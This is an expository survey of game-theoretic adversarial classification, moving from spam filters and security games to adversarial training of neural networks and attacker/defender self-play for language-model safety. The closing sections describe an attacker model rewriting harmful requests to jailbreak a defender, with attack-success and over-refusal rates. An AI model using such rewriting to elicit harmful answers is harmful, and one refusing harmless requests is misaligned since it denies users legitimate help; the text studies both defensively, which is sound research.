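An operator may not know whether spammers can observe the filter. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied this problem in games where a defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets and an attacker chooses one. Los Angeles airport used a program based on the commitment version of such a game to place police checkpoints and dog patrols.

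The earlier filter that divided its limited false alarms between advertisements and phishing has the same structure. At equilibrium it blocked two thirds of the phishing, and its loss was 0.952 per message. If spammers can see the filter, its best commitment is to block very slightly more than two thirds of the phishing. Spammers then send only advertisements, and the loss falls to about 0.667. The filter's settings are practically the same in both cases, so the operator can choose them without knowing whether spammers can see the filter.

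Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this is true of all security games in which a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of the group. Every optimal commitment is then also an equilibrium strategy for the defender, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium the attacker plays. These games share some convenient properties with zero-sum games, although many of them, including one of the paper's examples, are not strategically equivalent to any zero-sum game.

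The result can fail if the defender has to protect targets together. In another of their examples, one guard covers targets 1 and 2 as a pair. Without the guard, the defender gets 9 if the attacker chooses target 1 and −3 if the attacker chooses target 2. The guard adds 1 in either case. If the attacker can't observe the guard, the defender always guards the pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender visibly guards the pair only half the time, the two targets become equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender gets 9.5 if the attacker chooses target 1. A filter rule that blocks advertisements and phishing together could create the same situation, and weakening the rule could steer spammers towards advertisements.

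The two orders of play also require different knowledge. An operator who commits first has to know the spammers' payoffs, but the spammers only have to observe the filter. If neither side can observe the other, spammers have to know the operator's payoffs to predict the filter, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider harder to justify in practice.

### Learning what the spammer wants

When the two sides' payoffs don't add up to a fixed total, the operator needs to know something about the spammer's payoffs and may be able to learn it by experiment. In the strict-or-lenient game, for example, the operator could try being strict half the time, see whether the spam arrives disguised, and keep halving the range that could contain the critical probability. Ten trials would locate that probability, which is 1/6, to within about 0.001. This assumes that all spammers have the same costs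 and that none of them changes its response to mislead the operator.

Learning can be much harder when there are several types of spammer. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who repeatedly commits to a strategy without knowing the followers' payoffs or how common each type is. It measures regret, the total payoff lost compared with using the best commitment from the start.

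If the leader sees only each follower's action, then in some games with only a few actions and types, any method's regret grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, regret is on the order of 2⁶⁴. In these games, only a tiny range of commitments gives the leader a positive payoff, and all the others produce the same response, so the responses don't help the leader find that range. If the leader also learns each follower's type afterwards, regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

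A filter's operator usually sees the message but not the sender's aims, which corresponds to the harder case. Investigations that trace payments, like those of Levchenko and colleagues, could provide some of the missing information. The exponential result is also a worst case, and nobody has shown that spam filtering resembles the games Bollini and colleagues constructed to prove it.

Other recent work assumes that the operator knows more. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) assumes that the leader knows every type's payoffs and has to learn only how common each type is. Roussillon and Loiseau make the same assumption in a version of their model where the filter learns as messages arrive, and they also let the operator see each attacker's type after classifying the message. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers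 a firm that classifies two successive groups of people without knowing exactly how much changing their features costs them.

How spammers learn also matters. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes games, found by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, in which a leader who doesn't know the opponent's payoffs can learn the best commitment reasonably quickly against some learning opponents. In the same games, the leader needs exponentially many rounds against opponents who choose actions by their average past success. Spammers who keep sending whatever has got through most often would be the harder kind of opponent.

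## The assumption in adversarial training and language-model filters

Many present-day classifiers are neural networks, which small deliberate changes to their input can fool. The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training example, a simulated attacker searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, and the network then trains on the altered example. In symbols, the designer picks the network's weights θ to solve

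min over θ of the average of [max over changes η of size at most ε of error(*x* + η)],

where the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, call a 2018 paper by Madry and co-authors seminal for this approach.

If the attacker's payoff is the error rate and the classifier's is its accuracy, the two always add up to 1. The payoffs in adversarial training have this fixed total because the attacker gains from every kind of error and can alter examples of every class. The payoffs in the spam game had no fixed total when the classifier's payoff was accuracy, because a spammer gains nothing when the filter mislabels legitimate mail.

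### Why a higher loss may cause no errors

Like Brückner and his co-authors, designers who use adversarial training replace the error with a smooth surrogate loss. They choose one that is never smaller than the error. For a spam message with score *z*, where the filter catches it if *z* is above zero, one such loss is

log₂(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The loss equals 1 at the threshold and is larger for spam that gets through. Since the error can't exceed the loss, a filter that lowers the average loss to 0.1 has an error rate of at most 10%. But raising the loss doesn't necessarily cause an error.

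Suppose a spammer has two messages. The filter gives one a score of 1 and catches it, and gives the other a score of −1 and delivers it. The spammer can lower the two scores by a total of 2.

| Spammer's edit | Messages delivered | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.35 |
| Lower the caught message from 1 to −1 | 2 | 3.79 |
| Lower the delivered message from −1 to −3 | 1 | 4.85 |

An attacker who maximises the filter's loss, like the spammer in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments whose goal is directly opposed to the filter's, edits a message that was already getting through, whereas a real spammer would edit one that was caught. The filter therefore trains against a useless edit.

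The problem disappears if each message has its own edit limit and there are only two labels. The edit that raises the loss most then also lowers the score most, which gives the message its best chance of delivery.

With more labels, the problem can affect a single message. Suppose a mail program sorts messages into ten folders. One edit gives the right folder a probability of 0.11 and each of the others about 0.099. Another gives the right folder 0.49 and one wrong folder 0.51. The losses are 3.18 and 1.03, so an attacker who maximises the loss picks the first edit, even though the program still chooses the right folder. Robey and colleagues give an example of this kind.

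They conclude that using a surrogate in this way removes all guarantees about the trained classifier. That conclusion is too strong if the attacker finds the highest loss. No edit can cause an error greater than its loss, so the highest loss is an upper bound on the worst-case error. But the bound can be far too high to be useful, and in practice the attacker's search may miss the highest loss.

### Separate objectives for the attacker and the classifier

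Robey and colleagues keep the surrogate loss for the classifier but give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label *j*, the attacker searches for the change that maximises

score of label *j* − score of the right label,

then uses the change with the largest result. A positive result means an error. This difference is smooth, so the attacker can pursue errors directly. The classifier then minimises its usual loss on the altered example.

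The two objectives no longer add up to a constant, so the paper calls the game non-zero-sum. But the attacker still tries to maximize errors and the classifier is still trained to minimize them, so the new formulation is a better way to solve the original zero-sum game and isn't evidence that attackers have other aims. For a filter with two labels and a separate edit limit for each message, the attacker would choose the same edits under both formulations if it found the exact best move in each.

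The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show accuracy under a strong automatic attack called APGD. "Best" is the version that did best on validation images during training, and "final" is the version at the end of training.

| Training method | Unaltered images, best | Attacked images, best | Attacked images, final |
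|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 search steps | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| Separate objectives, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| Separate objectives, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With 10 steps, the best versions are equally accurate under attack, but the new method is 1.5 points more accurate at the end of training. If standard adversarial training continues for too long, the classifier tends to get worse at resisting attacks on new images. Against another attack, its accuracy fell from 45.91% to 39.45%, while the new method's fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. A designer who saves the best version therefore gains little robustness from the new method. The new method also needs more computation because it searches separately for each of the nine wrong labels.

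The new attack is more impressive as a test of existing classifiers. On nine leading ones, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses far more steps. An older attack that also targets particular wrong labels did slightly better than the new one on eight of the nine and matched it on the ninth. These results support the argument for pursuing errors directly, although the idea was not new. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument in a chapter based on the same paper, so it does not independently confirm it.

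### Spammers who stop when editing is pointless

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, object to assuming a worst-case attacker. They study filters whose features record only whether each word is present, as is common in spam filtering, and consider the zero-sum method of Teo and colleagues overly conservative for such filters, particularly when training uses an upper bound on the error.

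Suppose a filter catches messages that score above 0. A spam message scores 4.5, and the spammer can change two words, each of which lowers the score by 2. The edited message would score 0.5, so the filter would still catch it. But training often uses a surrogate for classification error, such as the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − *z*) for spam with score *z*. The edits raise this loss from 0 to 0.5, so a worst-case spammer, who maximizes the loss, would make them. A filter trained against that spammer may accept more false alarms to guard against edits that would gain a real spammer nothing.

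In Li and Vorobeychik's main model, the spammer looks for the smallest edit that gets the message delivered. If that edit exceeds the spammer's limit, the spammer sends the original. The model can count replacing a word with a synonym as a smaller change than deleting it. In a test on Enron email, substitution attacks considerably raised the error rates of four kinds of classifier.

Li and Vorobeychik find the best filter with an exact optimisation method that can handle only dozens of features. They also propose a simpler procedure for thousands of features. It trains a filter, finds the spammer's best edit of each spam message, adds the edited messages to the training data and trains again, until no new edits appear. This usually takes 5 to 20 rounds. If the procedure finds the spammer's true best edits, the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss any filter could achieve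 against this spammer.

Li and Vorobeychik tested these methods on three email collections and on handwritten digits. Against a spammer with a limited budget, the exact method significantly outperformed an ordinary support vector machine, one with a penalty that gives some protection against evasion, and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's commitment model. The simpler procedure did nearly as well. This comparison is only indirect evidence that worst-case planning is too conservative, because it did not include Teo and colleagues' worst-case method and the simulated spammer behaved as the new methods assumed. Li and Vorobeychik also report that the simpler procedure still worked well when the attacker behaved somewhat differently from the model.

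### Senders who want the right label

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, use one model for opponents and allies. Each person chooses a change to maximise

(1 if the classifier gives the label that the person wants, otherwise 0) − ½ × (size of the change).

Adversarial training assumes an attacker who always wants the wrong label. In spam filtering, spammers fit this description. Legitimate senders are allies because they always want the right label, which is the one the classifier is meant to give.

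Levanon and Rosenfeld found that the hinge loss works badly even when the people being classified want to help. Nobody in this model makes a change larger than 2, because the label isn't worth a larger one. Suppose two newsletters score 0.1 and 1.9, both just inside the spam range, and a change of size 1 lowers a score by 1. Both senders edit their newsletters until the score reaches 0, where the filter delivers them. The hinge loss for legitimate mail is max(0, 1 + *z*), where *z* is the score, so a filter trained on the edited messages has a loss of 1 on both, even though the first sender could have made a much larger change and the second was almost at the limit.

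Their solution is to calculate the loss from the original score and subtract the 2 that a sender could remove:

max(0, 1 + *z* − 2).

This gives 0 for the first newsletter and 0.9 for the second, so training now protects the sender who might fail to reach the threshold. An ordinary training method therefore may not work even when aims are aligned.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested a more general version on real ratings of 300 coats by 290 shoppers. They simulated how shoppers would adjust their profiles to make the system's predictions match their earlier ratings. With 24 earlier ratings per shopper, the new loss improved accuracy by 6.4% over the standard one when shoppers and the system used the same loss, and by less when they used different ones.

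### Attackers who want a particular error

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) applies the idea of self-interested opponents to neural networks. The attacker gains from only some of the network's mistakes. For example, someone selling a used watch online might alter a photograph so that a program overestimates the watch's quality, but would not want the program to underestimate it.

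The designer lists the goals an attacker might have and trains the classifier against whichever goal on the list would do the most damage. If the list contains every possible goal, this is ordinary adversarial training. The designer of a spam filter could list only the goal of getting spam delivered. The filter would then not have to prepare for attackers who make legitimate mail look like spam.

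One set of tests used CIFAR-10 and attackers who wanted each class mistaken for one particular other class. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacker with one target per class | Attacker who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the attacker's actual goal | 90.6 | 76.6 | 30.2 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 68.6 | 45.5 |

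Knowing the attacker's goal raised accuracy by 8 points under attack and by almost 11 points on unaltered images, but lowered it by 15 points against an attacker who wants to cause any error.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested what happens when the designer is wrong about the attacker's goal. CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They trained one network on the assumption that attackers want animals mistaken for vehicles or vehicles for animals. Against such attackers, it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training. Against attackers who wanted one animal mistaken for another, or one vehicle for another, it was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 46.4% for adversarial training.

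Specialising the network for the attacker's goal raises accuracy by 13 points if the designer has assumed the right goal and lowers it by 22.6 points if not. If only these two attackers are possible, the specialised network is better on average when the designer is more than about 63% sure of the goal. If attacks are rare, the designer can be less sure than that, because the specialised network was also 12.6 points more accurate on unaltered images.

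Designers can reduce the risk by sometimes training against other goals. In another test, this mixed training still protected better against the expected attacker than adversarial training did, even with 80% of the training spread over other goals. But it protected less well than adversarial training against the worst unexpected attacker, even when it was spread evenly over all the goals.

Past attacks can also reveal the attacker's goal. When Ehrenberg and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, its wrong labels were enough to identify every target. An adversarially trained network resisted many attacks, and its labels identified the target in only 54.2% of the attacks. Examining the changes to the images identified every target. These results are for images, and a filter's operator usually sees the edited message without the original.

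### Language models trained against an attacker

A language model that answers requests can make the same two kinds of mistake as a spam filter. It can comply with a harmful request, which is like delivering spam, or refuse a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Developers have begun to train these models against a second model that rewrites requests to cause such mistakes.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets the payoffs as zero-sum. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender replies, and a separate model judges the result. The defender gets one reward for avoiding harmful content and another for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. If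 each reward is worth 1, the defender's payoffs are as follows.

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker thus gains when the defender refuses a harmless request, although someone seeking dangerous information would gain nothing from that refusal. Liu and colleagues include harmless requests because, if every request in training were harmful, the defender could succeed by refusing everything.

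The attacker also gets a reward for preserving the original intent of the request. This reward depends only on the attacker's own move, so, like a penalty for editing, it leaves the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. Both roles also get a reward for using the right format, which preserves this equivalence if the defender's formatting doesn't depend on the request.

Liu and colleagues chose a zero-sum game because it let them prove that the defender responds safely to every request at equilibrium. The proof uses a simpler payoff, in which the defender gets −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. If some request led to an unsafe response at equilibrium, the attacker could always send it, and the defender would get −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. The guarantee does not hold exactly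 for the payoffs in the table, where a harmful answer to a harmless request scores the same as a refusal.

*MAGIC* (2026), which models the attacker and defender as moving in turn, also points out that if the defender chooses responses at random, the theorem covers only their average value. A defender who gives an excellent answer worth 1 half the time and an unsafe one worth −1 the other half averages 0. *MAGIC*'s own theorem covers every response the defender might give.

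On Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test set from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training against fixed attacks reduced it to 50.5%. But the model trained with Self-RedTeam also complied with fewer disguised harmless requests, 96.9% compared with 98.8% for the model trained on fixed attacks. These results support training against an attacker that adapts. They don't show whether other payoffs would work better, because both roles' payoffs were zero-sum throughout.

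*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one model in both roles with zero-sum rewards. A judge scores each response from 1 (a safe refusal or redirection) to 5 (complete compliance with a harmful request), and the method converts this score into opposite rewards for the two roles. The stated reason for opposite rewards is to keep training stable and stop both roles from improving their rewards at the same time. This is a reason to train with a zero-sum game regardless of what real attackers want.

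The same approach can train a separate safety classifier. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2025 system DuoGuard trains one alongside a model that generates attacks.

### When gibberish is a third outcome

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject zero-sum payoffs because they can reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe related information. Gibberish does neither, so it lowers the defender's payoff and, in a zero-sum game, raises the attacker's. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

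The table uses invented numbers to show the difference for a harmful request.

| Response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, and gibberish may be easier to cause. The payoffs of the defender and the AdvGame attacker add up to 0 for gibberish and 1 for each of the other two responses. Farokhi's proof that catches and evasions have a fixed total relies on there being exactly two outcomes, and gibberish is a third.

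This objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If its judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, gibberish counts as a safe answer. The attacker then gains from gibberish on harmful requests, where the defender should have refused, but the defender gets the full score on harmless ones.

AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, because Paulus and colleagues think a model that can write harmful attacks will be an unsafe defender. In the idealised version of their game, the defender's best response to each request doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. In practice, the attacker's payoffs matter because they determine which requests the defender trains on.

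AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model related to the one above. The table shows the success rates of attacks from WildJailbreak and another collection, HarmBench, and includes modified versions of AdvGame.

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame, version closest to Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 22.3% |
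| AdvGame without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| AdvGame with responses scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame with an attacker that doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Most of the improvement on HarmBench can't come from the attacker's payoffs. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam has non-zero-sum payoffs and separate models, but its HarmBench result is only 1.9 points better than Self-RedTeam's. Full AdvGame also has a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring each one, and it generates training examples with a running average of recent versions of the models. Without the averaging, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on both collections. When the attacker was trained only to use the right format, with no reward for fooling the defender, the HarmBench result hardly changed.

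The payoffs may matter more on WildJailbreak, where the version closest to Self-RedTeam was 18.8 points better. But that version also used two separate models instead of one shared model, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

On WildJailbreak, the safer models also refused more harmless requests. The original Qwen model complied with all of the harmless requests, the Self-RedTeam version with 98.4% and the AdvGame version with 94.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, compliance was 98.8% originally, 72.8% with Self-RedTeam and 69.9% with AdvGame. On another collection, XSTest, however, AdvGame raised Llama's compliance from 84.4% to 88.0%.

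Paulus and colleagues had to train their own Self-RedTeam version of Llama using the published code, and measured 72.8% compliance on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for theirs. The false-alarm rate can therefore vary more between two versions of the same method, or two ways of measuring it, than between the zero-sum and non-zero-sum methods compared here.
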